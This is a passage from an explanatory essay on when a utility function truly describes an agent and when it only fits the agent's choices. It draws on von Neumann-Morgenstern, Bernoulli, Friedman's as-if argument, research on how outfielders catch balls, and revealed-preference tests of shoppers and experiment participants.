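# "As if" preferences: when a utility function describes an agent and when it only fits the agent's choices

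## What it means to say that someone maximises utility

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. Economists use such functions to model shoppers and investors, philosophers to state what rational choice requires, and AI researchers to describe programs that choose actions. When they say that an agent "maximises utility", they may mean either that its choices form a pattern that a set of numbers can reproduce, or that something in the agent works out how good each option is and acts on the result. Habit or good manners can produce the same pattern without any such calculation, so the pattern is not by itself evidence that the agent calculates how good its options are.

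### An ordering and its numbers

Suppose Mara can have a mango, a pear or an apple, and she likes the mango best and the apple least. Her ranking is a preference ordering, meaning it is complete (for any two of the fruits, she prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (since she prefers mango to pear and pear to apple, she prefers mango to apple). Here are two sets of numbers that represent this ordering.

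| | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| mango | 3 | 100 |
| pear | 2 | 7 |
| apple | 1 | −4 |

Both columns are utility functions for Mara. They predict the same choice from every menu, where a menu is the set of options open to her at one time. If the shop has run out of mangoes, for example, both predict that she will take the pear. These predictions depend only on the order of the numbers, so nothing she does makes the mango one unit better than the pear rather than ninety-three.

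*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, has a homely way of showing why this works. Someone lists the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. Completeness means that every option gets a line, and transitivity means that no option needs two. Any numbering that rises up the page will then do. If Mara instead preferred mango to pear, pear to apple and apple to mango, no numbering would do, because the mango's number would have to be higher than itself. This is the simplest case of a representation theorem: a proof that if preferences meet certain conditions, some function of a certain kind reproduces them. (With infinitely many options the proof also needs a condition called continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking.)

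Utility in this sense marks a fruit's place in Mara's ranking. It is not pleasure, or something she wants in addition to fruit. "She took the mango because it had more utility" therefore means only that she took the mango because she preferred it, though it seems to give a further cause.

### When the options are lotteries

The numbers begin to matter when chance is involved, as when Mara must choose between a pear for certain and a ticket with an even chance of a mango or an apple. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this, in effect, as EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), where A is the act and o runs over its outcomes. With the first column's utilities, the ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as the pear's.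 With the second column's, it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−4) = 48, against 7 for the pear. Both columns rank the fruits in the same order, but only the second ranks the ticket above the pear, and watching Mara choose between fruits can't show which column is right.

Suppose someone prefers a mango to a pear and a pear to an apple. We can assign utilities to the fruits by watching her choose between lottery tickets. We set the apple at 0 and the mango at 1, though both numbers are arbitrary. We then offer her a choice between a pear and a ticket that pays a mango with probability p and an apple otherwise, and raise p until she no longer minds which she gets. If this happens at 0.7, the pear's utility is 0.7. We can now use the function to predict her choices between offers she hasn't yet seen. A ticket with a 0.8 chance of a pear (otherwise an apple) has an expected utility of 0.56, and one with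 a 0.6 chance of a mango (otherwise an apple) has 0.60, so she should choose the second.

That prediction rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions, there is a utility function over the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions include completeness, transitivity and continuity, which here requires that some lottery between the mango and the apple be exactly as good to Mara as the pear. Another condition, independence, requires that when two lotteries differ in only one prize, her preference between them match her preference between those prizes. A further condition makes a lottery whose prizes are lotteries equivalent to a simple lottery with the same final chances, so enjoyment of the gamble itself cannot affect her preferences.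 When all these conditions hold, only the zero and the unit of the function are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The conditions are stronger than they look. Hausman imagines someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture. Continuity commits this person to accepting some small risk of the torture to get the $100, and it is far from obvious that refusing would be irrational. People don't reliably meet even the basic conditions. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati 2023) collects findings that people are often undecided between lotteries, and that their preferences can be cyclical when a higher payoff comes with a lower probability.

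The theorem starts with preferences and derives a utility function from them. Mara, for example, did not have the number 0.7 in mind before anyone offered her tickets. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* concludes that decision theory need not assume that people have precise numerical desires. If someone's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, a theorist can represent that person as having such desires.

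### Bernoulli's older picture

Utility entered the theory of risk two centuries earlier, when it was used to evaluate choices rather than inferred from them. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, which appeared in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, describes a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. By the rule that mathematicians then used, the ticket is worth 10,000. Bernoulli thought that the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The worth of a gamble must then depend on how much utility a gain brings to the particular person.

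Bernoulli supposed that a tiny gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. This means dy = b dx/x, where x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant. Adding up the gains gives y = b log(x/a), where a is the starting wealth. He could then put a price on a gamble. If two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair game, each ends up with 50 or 150. The certain sum whose utility equals the average utility of those two outcomes is √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats, so the game costs each player more than 13 ducats even though it is fair. For a player who starts with 200, the same stake costs only about 6.

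Bernoulli was writing mostly about what a prudent person should pay, but his rule can also be read as a description of how a person thinks when choosing. Moscati spells out this reading in five steps. The person determines the utility of each outcome of a lottery, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, does the same for every other lottery, and picks the lottery with the highest total. The utilities are inputs to the choice on this reading, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version the person ranks the lotteries and takes the top one without using the utility function.

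The two functions need not have the same shape. Mara's 0.7 could mean that she finds a pear nearly as good as a mango. It could also mean that she puts the pear halfway between the other two fruits and dislikes leaving her dessert to chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's function combines how much she wants each fruit and how she feels about risk into one number, while Bernoulli's is meant to capture only how much she wants each fruit.

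Economists and philosophers often don't distinguish the two versions, and for many purposes this does no harm. It becomes a mistake when someone derives a utility function from choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and then uses it to explain the same choices, as Bernoulli would. Suppose we say, "Mara turned down the ticket because its expected utility was 0.5 and the pear's was 0.7." We got the 0.7 from her turning down tickets like that one, so we are treating a summary of her choices as the reason for them, as though she had calculated the utilities.

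### Fitting and driving

A utility function fits a set of choices when each chosen option has the highest utility among those available. Someone who uses an as-if model claims only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising the function, whether or not it is. The economist Milton Friedman made this kind of claim famous. A process model, by contrast, is meant to describe the steps that produce the choice.

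Good process models are hard to find. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues offer one for choices between gambles, the Priority Heuristic, which replaces multiplying and adding with a checklist. A person using it first compares the gambles' worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the biggest prize, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is better. Otherwise, she compares the chances of those worst outcomes. If the chances differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the gamble with the smaller chance of its worst outcome. If they don't, she takes the gamble with the bigger top prize.

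Moscati applies the checklist to a choice between a gamble that pays $120 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and one that pays $50 with probability 0.15 and otherwise $5. The worst outcomes differ by $5, which is less than $12, and their probabilities differ by only 0.05, so the checklist selects the gamble with the larger top prize, $120. Someone who multiplies each payoff's utility by its probability and adds the results, counting each dollar as one unit of utility, makes the same choice by a quite different process, since the totals are 12 and 11.75. If the top prize drops to $110, the checklist still selects that gamble, but the person who multiplies and adds gets 11 against 11.75 and chooses the other. Even then, a utility function that gives large prizes extra weight would fit both of the checklist's choices.

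Moscati argues that all current models of decision-making, including the checklist, are as-if models. People do not notice themselves doing the sums these models require, and psychologists find that people are poor at much easier arithmetic. This is good evidence against conscious calculation, but weaker evidence against unconscious processes. Moscati regards explanations that appeal to unconscious processes as as-if models under a more convoluted name, though he allows that decision theory may one day be read more literally.

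The underlying distinction is older than this dispute. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines boys learning English at two Danish schools, one using an old-fashioned grammar and the other a modern one. The two sets of rules allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine used "guides" only for rules that the speaker knows and can state, which is too narrow for animals, machines and many human habits. We can say more broadly that a goal, rule or role "drives" behaviour when it is among the causes, so that changing it changes what the agent does. If the teachers at one school revise a rule and drill their pupils in the new version, those boys will start to speak differently and the others will not, even though the two groups spoke alike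 before.

An internalised goal, a role or a norm can drive an agent's behaviour. An internalised goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and adjusts behaviour towards it when circumstances change. For example, a commuter who wants to be home by six finds the usual road shut and takes another. A role is a position, such as guest, trustee or assistant, that carries expectations about how its holder acts. A norm is a shared rule about what people may or should do in a kind of situation.

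A utility function can accommodate all of these. Hausman gives the example of Bonnie, who would like to go out with her friends but stays in because she has promised to babysit. In ordinary speech, her promise outweighed her preference. Economists count the promise among the things that shape her preference, and say that she preferred to stay in. The ranking "staying in above going out" fits her choice that evening, but we can't predict from the ranking on its own that she will go out if the parents cancel.

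### Four questions to ask of a utility function

The same four questions apply to a taxi driver, a monkey and a language model.

1. Does the function predict choices that played no part in fitting it? Checking it against fresh choices of the same kind is a hold-out test. Mara's 0.7 can take such a test, because it yields forecasts about new tickets. The modeller must also fix in advance what counts as the same option. If "a mango when the alternative is a pear" and "a mango when the alternative is an apple" are different options, even preferences that run in a circle will fit some ordering. Hausman takes over a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, which is to separate two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That blocks the trick, at the price of needing a view about what it is rational to care about.

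2. Does it still predict when the menu, the stakes or the role change? This is a transfer test, and a function can pass the hold-out test and fail here. In the studies that Moscati reviews, preferences between lotteries are fairly steady over time. Yet an extra option on the menu can shift them, people are more cautious when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars, and two theoretically equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers.

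3. Does anything inside the agent correspond to it? The counterpart might be a full calculation, a bare ranking or an internalised goal, and there may be none. Good predictions do not settle the matter, as the Danish schoolboys show. Whether preferences are mental states at all is itself in dispute.

4. What is the model for: prediction, explanation, judging welfare or control? A sales forecast may need only a pattern that lasts. Explanation seems to call for the real mechanism, though Moscati holds that a fictional one can still explain if it organises the facts and accounts for the choices. Judging welfare requires premises that no fit can supply. Parents who choose shoes for a seven-year-old are not thinking of their own good, and Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, does not prefer death to eloping with her. Control depends on knowing what drives the behaviour.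 A better party may do little to get Bonnie out of the house, while a call from the parents to say they are staying in would do it at once.

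## Catching a ball and playing billiards: the original "as if" argument

Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the as-if reading of expected utility in a 1948 paper, which defended the theory against the objection that nobody calculates expected utility. Their hypothesis was that in a particular class of decisions people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility" (quoted in Moscati). They therefore did not think it mattered whether people say they calculate, or whether psychologists can find evidence that they do. Friedman extended the argument to economics in general in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), using the examples of a falling ball, a tree, a billiard player and a firm.

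### The ball, the tree, the billiard player and the firm

A body in a vacuum falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so it falls 64 feet in the first two seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof takes very nearly the time this formula gives, even though the air around it has a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch. The ball falls as if it were in a vacuum. Friedman thinks it is foolish to test this claim by asking whether 15 is close enough to zero, the pressure in a vacuum, because the only way to find out is to drop things. The formula is far off for a feather in the same air. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches its top speed well before it lands.

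Friedman concludes from the feather example that anyone who proposes the formula must also say in what circumstances it works, or how large its errors are in each. He writes that this statement is "itself an essential part of the hypothesis", and he expects it to be revised repeatedly in light of experience. By that standard, "people maximise expected utility" is an incomplete hypothesis until someone specifies which people and which decisions it covers.

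Friedman suggests that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allow, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill. Leaves actually grow better where there is more sun, without seeking it. Friedman prefers this second explanation because it belongs to a more general theory, which covers more phenomena and has survived more chances to be proved wrong, not because it is more realistic. So he does see a use for process models when they are more general.

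An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths, could judge the angles exactly by eye, and could calculate at lightning speed. We have confidence in this hypothesis because he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result as the calculation, even though he may say that he "just figures it out". Similarly, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until the extra cost equalled the extra revenue.

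In both cases, selection explains why the expert acts as if calculating. A firm may decide by habit or even by chance. If its decisions happen to be close to the profitable ones, it will prosper and grow, and otherwise it will tend to run out of money. An observer who sees only the survivors will therefore find that the formula fits them, however they make their decisions. Armen Alchian made a similar argument in 1950, as Friedman acknowledges.

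The argument covers only those who have passed the filter, in conditions like those in which they passed it. It gives no reason to expect a beginner at billiards to play by the formulas, or an expert to do so on a sloping table. Survival may also require much less than maximising. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, quotes the economist Gary Becker, who thought counterexamples were easy to construct. Becker took the argument to show instead that even irrational firms have to live within a budget.

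Lehtinen also shows that the four examples involve different kinds of as-if claim. He separates the claim that A behaves as if it were B from the "attribution" behind it, which is that A is B. Some as-if claims, such as the one about the falling ball, leave out a factor because it is negligible. That claim becomes more accurate as the air pressure approaches zero. Others, such as those about the leaves, the billiard player and the firm, ascribe thoughts to something in order to describe its behaviour. In these cases, the attribution can be completely false without making the description any worse. For example, leaves can't do physics, but this doesn't affect how well the claim describes their positions. A modeller may also use "as if" only to avoid taking a position on what is in someone's mind, as many economists do when they speak of maximising utility.

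### How a fielder could manage without the physics

Friedman's argument didn't require him to explain how the billiard player actually makes his shots, but psychologists have studied a comparable skill in detail. A baseball outfielder has a few seconds to reach the place where a high ball will come down. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) gives an as-if account in Friedman's style: the fielder calculates the landing point from the wind and the ball's starting position, speed and spin, then runs there. Some people have believed a similar account literally. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* cites a 1995 claim by Chodosh, Lifson and Tabin that Willie Mays and other skilled outfielders could predict where to meet a ball from the first part of its flight and didn't need to keep watching it.

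The main alternative goes back to a 1968 analysis by Seville Chapman, and it needs only a cue, something the fielder can see and respond to as she runs. Suppose that a ball comes straight towards her at horizontal speed v and stays in the air for T seconds. If we ignore air resistance and her own height, the ball's height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t). If she is standing at the landing point, the ball still has a horizontal distance of v(T − t) to cover. The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by that distance:

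tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, which is about 0.33 per second when g is 9.81 metres per second per second and v is 15 metres per second. The table shows how three fielders would see a ball that travels at this speed and lands 60 metres away after four seconds.

| Seconds after the hit | Height of ball | Tangent for a fielder at the landing point | Tangent for a fielder 10 m too far forward | Tangent for a fielder 10 m too far back |
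|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 m | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 19.6 m | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 14.7 m | 0.98 | 2.94 | 0.59 |

The tangent rises faster and faster if the fielder is too far forward and the ball will go over her head, and more and more slowly if she is too far back and the ball will drop in front of her. She can therefore run back when the rise speeds up and run in when it slows down. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation because the tangent corresponds to the height of the ball's image on an upright screen, and the fielder runs so that the image rises at a constant speed.

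This brings her to the ball. If she keeps the tangent equal to kt, where k is any positive constant, her horizontal distance from the ball is the ball's height divided by the tangent, or g(T − t)/(2k). That distance reaches zero when t = T, so she and the ball arrive together. She does not need to know the landing point, the flight time, the ball's speed or the strength of gravity.

But she will run differently from a fielder who calculates where the ball will land. A fielder who starts 10 metres too far back and knows the landing point can sprint there at 6 metres per second and wait more than two seconds for the ball. If she instead keeps the tangent rising steadily from the start, she jogs in at 2.5 metres per second and arrives just in time. Berg and Gigerenzer report that fielders don't typically run to the spot and wait, and that even experts find it very hard to point to where a ball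 will land.

Berg and Gigerenzer propose a slightly different rule, the gaze heuristic, which they call a "genuine process model". The fielder waits until the ball is high and then runs so as to keep the angle itself constant. This rule would also lead to a catch, but it can make the fielder run unnecessarily. In the example above, a fielder who was already at the landing point and fixed the angle when the ball was highest would back away 7.5 metres during the third second, then run back during the fourth. Under Chapman's rule she would stand still. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001) found in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory* that fielders let the angle keep increasing at a diminishing rate, which fits Chapman's rule better than the gaze heuristic.

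Real baseballs don't follow parabolas, because air resistance slows them down. McLeod and his colleagues point out that Chapman's derivation therefore doesn't apply to baseball, although the strategy still works on real trajectories. It is less reliable when a ball has a lot of spin. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high hits that loop near the top of their flight and then speed up horizontally on the way down. Even professionals run back and forth under them, as we would expect if they were following a cue that had become misleading. A fielder who kept recalculating the ball's path but left out the spin might do the same, so these errors suggest that fielders follow a cue but don't prove it.

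### Experiments on rival cues

Chapman's rule covers only running forwards and backwards. For balls that go to one side, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed another cue in 1995. They argued that people seem to be bad at judging acceleration, so fielders might instead run so that the ball's image travels in a straight line (abstract reprinted in *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls*, on the blog ncbi rofl, 2010). The ratio tan α/tan β then stays constant, where β is the horizontal angle between the ball and the place it came from. The ratio was roughly constant in the catches they analysed, and the fielders ran along slightly curved paths, as the theory predicts. But β never exceeded 8 degrees in those catches, and the published paths were all of fielders running forwards.

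McLeod and his colleagues tried a wider range. They projected tennis balls from a height of 14.75 metres towards five cricketers and a football goalkeeper, who each started 13.5 metres away. The balls stayed in the air for less than two seconds and fell anywhere within about 10 metres of the fielder. From 165 successful catches, the researchers worked out what each fielder had seen before setting off forwards or backwards, and checked which cue gave the right direction. The straight-line cue was right in 51 of 88 catches, no better than chance, and the acceleration cue was right in 81. They also had a simpler explanation for the curved paths, which was that fielders began to move sideways about 0.2 seconds before they moved forwards or backwards. This would bend their paths whatever cue they were using.

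In 2006 McLeod, Reed and Dienes added a second rule to Chapman's, for how fast the fielder turns to keep the ball in view. A simulated fielder following both rules ran along paths that the researchers could not tell apart from those of real fielders. This match supports the theory just as fitting someone's choices supports a utility function, but it leaves open whether some other process would produce the same paths.

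Fink, Foo and Warren tried to rule out other processes in 2009 by changing what fielders saw in mid-catch. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore virtual-reality headsets and chased simulated balls around a room 40 feet square. Some balls flew along physically impossible paths. A fielder who had used the laws of motion to work out a landing point early in the flight should have gone to the wrong place, but the players kept tracking the ball and ran forwards or backwards to cancel its optical acceleration. Brown University (2010) reported that Warren took this as evidence against theories in which people have a mental model of physical laws.

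Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) have since reopened the question in *The predictive outfielder*, which models a fielder who predicts where the ball will land and keeps revising the prediction as she runs. The model estimates the remaining flight time as 2sγ̇/(gθ cos γ), where s is the ball's real diameter, g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle the ball takes up in the eye, γ is its angle of elevation and γ̇ is the rate at which that elevation changes. It then uses this time to calculate where the ball will land relative to her. They argue that under normal gravity this fielder runs almost exactly like one who cancels acceleration, so Fink's results do not show which method real fielders use.

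They therefore changed gravity in a virtual scene, where eleven people in headsets each faced 900 flights of a football, with gravity and the ball's size at their normal values or 10 per cent above or below. Cancelling acceleration works at any strength of gravity, but someone who expects Earth's gravity will mispredict the ball's flight when gravity changes. The participants' paths did shift with gravity, in the direction the predictive model implied. The acceleration model could not reproduce the shift even with more adjustable parameters.

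This is good evidence that people can use what they know about gravity when they run for a ball. It is weaker evidence about outfielders, because the task encouraged prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and the participants had to press a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. The ball always landed only 3 metres from where they started. Some of the results also fit the model awkwardly. The model uses the ball's size, but size made little difference to the participants' paths, and they seemed to rely more on Earth's gravity in their timing than in their running. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people fall back on prior knowledge when they can no longer see the ball.

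Fielders may also use different processes to judge whether they can catch a ball and to run for it. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not judge whether a ball is catchable by cancelling its acceleration, although that strategy has been the leading account of how they run for it. Optimisation may still be part of the explanation. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model that treats catching as optimal control under uncertainty, to explain why fielders seem to follow different rules in different conditions.

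### Are the psychological models any better?

Berg and Gigerenzer mention the fielder while criticising behavioural economics. Behavioural economists promise more realistic psychology, but according to Berg and Gigerenzer, they add new terms to the utility function and still assume that people maximise it, which only makes the calculation harder. The main example Berg and Gigerenzer give is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised to account for choices that violate expected utility theory. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give probabilities too much or too little weight.

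Take a choice between $64 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $36. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the value of a gain is the square root of the dollars, and that a chance p of winning the larger prize gets a weight of p². Someone who followed the later, cumulative version of prospect theory step by step would convert $100, $36 and $64 into values of 10, 6 and 8, and the 0.5 chance of the larger prize into a weight of 0.25, leaving 0.75 for the smaller one. The gamble is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, which is less than 8, so she would take the $64. Someone who used the Priority Heuristic, Gigerenzer's checklist for gambles, would make the same choice in fewer steps. She would compare the worst outcomes, $36 and $64, and take the $64 because they differ by more than a tenth of the top prize, without considering the probabilities.

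The checklist also predicts well. When researchers fitted prospect theory's five parameters to people's choices in 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched the majority's choice in 99 per cent of the pairs. When they used parameters from an earlier study, it matched 75 per cent. The checklist, which has no parameters to adjust, matched 85 per cent. Berg and Gigerenzer rightly treat the 75 per cent as a fairer measure of prospect theory than the 99. But the checklist could predict what most people choose even if none of them followed it.

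Moscati considers both to be as-if models and gives reasons for not reading either literally. If people really weighted probabilities, the woman choosing between the gambles would have to know that her chance was 0.5 and still treat it as 0.25. The checklist's inventors say that people don't use it when one gamble's expected value is at least twice the other's, so before using it she would have to work out that the gamble is worth $68 on average and compare that with $64. The checklist also ignores any prizes between the best and the worst, while experiments indicate that people take them into account. Simpler rules, such as always taking the option with the best worst outcome, are easier to believe in but fit people's choices badly. Still, Moscati doesn't need the mechanism to be real, and adds that even a made-up one can suggest how to influence people's choices.

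Moscati limits his arguments to decision theory, and the fielder shows why that limit matters. Outfielders are no more aware of cancelling the acceleration of a tangent than shoppers are of multiplying utilities by probabilities, so if we went by introspection alone, the cue theory would be an as-if model too. But researchers altered what people saw and checked which theory predicted the change in how they ran. Such experiments can provide evidence about unconscious processes, so "unconscious" need not be a fancy word for "as if". Still, the results give some support to Moscati's caution. Researchers disagree about whether a fielder predicts the landing point, even though they can record her position many times a second in a task with an obvious goal, and a choice between two lotteries gives them much less evidence.

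Berg and Gigerenzer's evidence that fielders don't calculate where the ball will land is weaker than it first appears. Fielders don't run to the spot and wait, which counts against the idea that they calculate once and then sprint, but not against the idea that they keep updating a prediction. They also can't point to the landing place, but people often can't report what guides a skilled movement. Berg and Gigerenzer's argument that the process matters to anyone who wants to improve performance is stronger. A coach can't work out from a tally of past catches how to help fielders improve. If they calculate from speed, spin and wind, a screen in the outfield that displays those figures ought to help them. If they follow the ball by eye, the coach would do better to work on their eyesight and running speed.

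Friedman could agree with most of this. A utility function that gives higher numbers to places nearer the landing point will predict fairly well where a good outfielder ends up. It won't predict her route, and it may go wrong when the ball has a lot of spin. By Friedman's own rule, the hypothesis should include those limits, but ordinary catches don't reveal them. Physicists can explain why a feather falls differently from a ball because they have a theory of air resistance, and the cue theory can similarly explain why a spinning pop-up differs from an ordinary catch.

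## Shoppers on a budget: what passing a consistency test shows

Economists who study shoppers often have only a record of prices and purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson showed how they could work from such records alone, without measuring utility or asking people what they were thinking. Economists who use his approach, called revealed preference theory, check whether a shopper's purchases contradict one another. If they don't, some utility function fits them all.

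### How purchases contradict each other

Suppose Lena buys only rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 1 euro a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans, or (1, 2) for short. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (rice 1, beans 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2 (rice 2, beans 1) | 4 | 5 |

In the first week Lena paid 5 euros for (1, 2) when she could have had (2, 1) for 4. If she buys what she likes best and always prefers more food to less, she must prefer (1, 2). But in the second week she paid 5 euros for (2, 1) when (1, 2) would have cost 4, so by the same reasoning she must prefer (2, 1). No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both purchases.

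Basket A is directly revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more. A is revealed preferred to B if a chain of one or more such comparisons leads from A to B. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the shopper never buys B when A is strictly cheaper. The chains matter because a shopper could buy A over B, B over C and C over A without reversing any one comparison.

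Suppose Lena's two purchases were swapped, so that she bought (2, 1) in the first week and (1, 2) in the second. She would spend 4 euros each week, and the other basket would have cost 5. Neither purchase would reveal a preference between the two baskets, so her choices would no longer contradict each other.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all an economist needs to check. A finite set of purchases satisfies it if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them, where "well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, rises with the amount of each good and is concave (roughly, extra food never adds more utility than the same amount did before). To build such a function, we look for a utility U and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases i and j

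Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of basket i at prices j − cost of basket j at prices j)

Here λ stands for the extra utility of one more euro. For Lena's swapped purchases, we can set both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1, because each basket would have cost 1 euro more than she spent in the other week, and 0 is less than 1. For r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, the utility is then the smaller of r + 2b − 4 and 2r + b − 4. No basket she could have bought for 4 euros in either week has a higher utility than the one she chose that week.

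The function √(rb) fits the same two purchases, but the two functions make different predictions when rice costs 1 euro, beans cost 3 and Lena has 6 euros to spend. The first predicts 6 kilos of rice and no beans, and √(rb) predicts 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. Any way of spending the 6 euros that includes some rice would be consistent with what she has bought so far. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices. Passing GARP shows only that past purchases are consistent, so an economist who wants to forecast next week's has to assume something more about the shape of the function.

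Most people's choices contain some contradictions, so economists also measure how serious these are, usually with Afriat's efficiency index. For a given fraction e, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In Lena's contradictory version, each rejected basket cost 4 euros when she spent 5, so the index is 4/5, or 0.8. On this measure she wasted up to a fifth of her money, since each week she could have spent 4 euros instead of 5 and got a basket she had shown she preferred. An index of 1 usually means that there are no contradictions, although Andrews points out that the index can also be 1 when a contradiction depends on two baskets costing exactly the same.

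### Crisps, juice and Dutch savers

Household spending records are poorly suited to this test. Market prices change little from year to year, and the data lump many goods together. Tastes may also change between purchases. Experimenters avoid these problems by setting the prices themselves and collecting all the choices in one sitting.

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), tested the consistency of choices made by 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant got a packet of 11 pages, each listing three to seven bundles of small bags of crisps and boxes of juice that a shopper with a fixed budget could have afforded at some pair of prices. The participants circled the bundle they liked best on each page, went through the packet again to make any changes, and then received the bundle they had circled on one of the pages.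 The researchers counted each choice that conflicted with at least one other as a violation. For comparison, they simulated people who chose at random but were more likely to pick the more popular bundles.

| | Average violations | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Eleven-year-olds | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
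| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the youngest children chose far more consistently than they would have at random, and the eleven-year-olds did about as well as the undergraduates. Among the eleven-year-olds, scores on a school mathematics test were not significantly related to consistency. The children may well have known what they liked without being able to reason about it.

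The researchers had first tried to use economics graduate students and professors as their adult standard, but had to give up. These participants knew the theory, and said afterwards that they had cared mainly about avoiding embarrassing inconsistencies and only secondarily about the snacks. Most had chosen bundles at the ends of the list. Someone who always takes as much juice as possible, for instance, can never contradict herself. A utility function that counts only boxes of juice would fit her choices perfectly, even though she made them mainly to look rational in front of colleagues.

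Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much larger test on 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a position on a line on a graph. On one line in the instructions, she could have 20 points in blue and 41 in red, 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red, or any other combination on the line. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, she received 25 cents a point for one of the rounds. The slope of the line works like a pair of prices because it sets how many red points she gives up for each extra blue one.

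The average efficiency index was 0.881, so the typical participant wasted up to 12 per cent of her budget. About 23 per cent of participants had no violations. Choi and colleagues found an average of 0.92 among people under 35 and 0.84 among those over 65. People with more education or income also scored somewhat higher.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person who managed each household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and families, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19 per cent more wealth. The link hardly changed when they also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected length of life. They interpret it as a sign that some people are better at making decisions, in the laboratory and outside it. That is plausible, though the study can't rule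 out that people with money to manage get more practice at this kind of trade-off. Either way, the score seems to reflect something lasting about a person, though not necessarily a habit of maximising anything, since care and patience with graphs would also raise it.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Twenty-nine of the participants almost always put all their points into the same account. This is consistent, but on many of the lines the other account offered more points for the same chance of winning. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the two accounts exchanged. Someone who sees that the accounts are equally likely to pay should remain consistent when these choices are added, but the average index dropped from 0.881 to 0.733. Oddly, the stricter index added no information about wealth once they had taken the ordinary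 one into account.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the participant may have slipped with the mouse or judged each choice against a reference point that changed from round to round.

### How hard is the test to fail?

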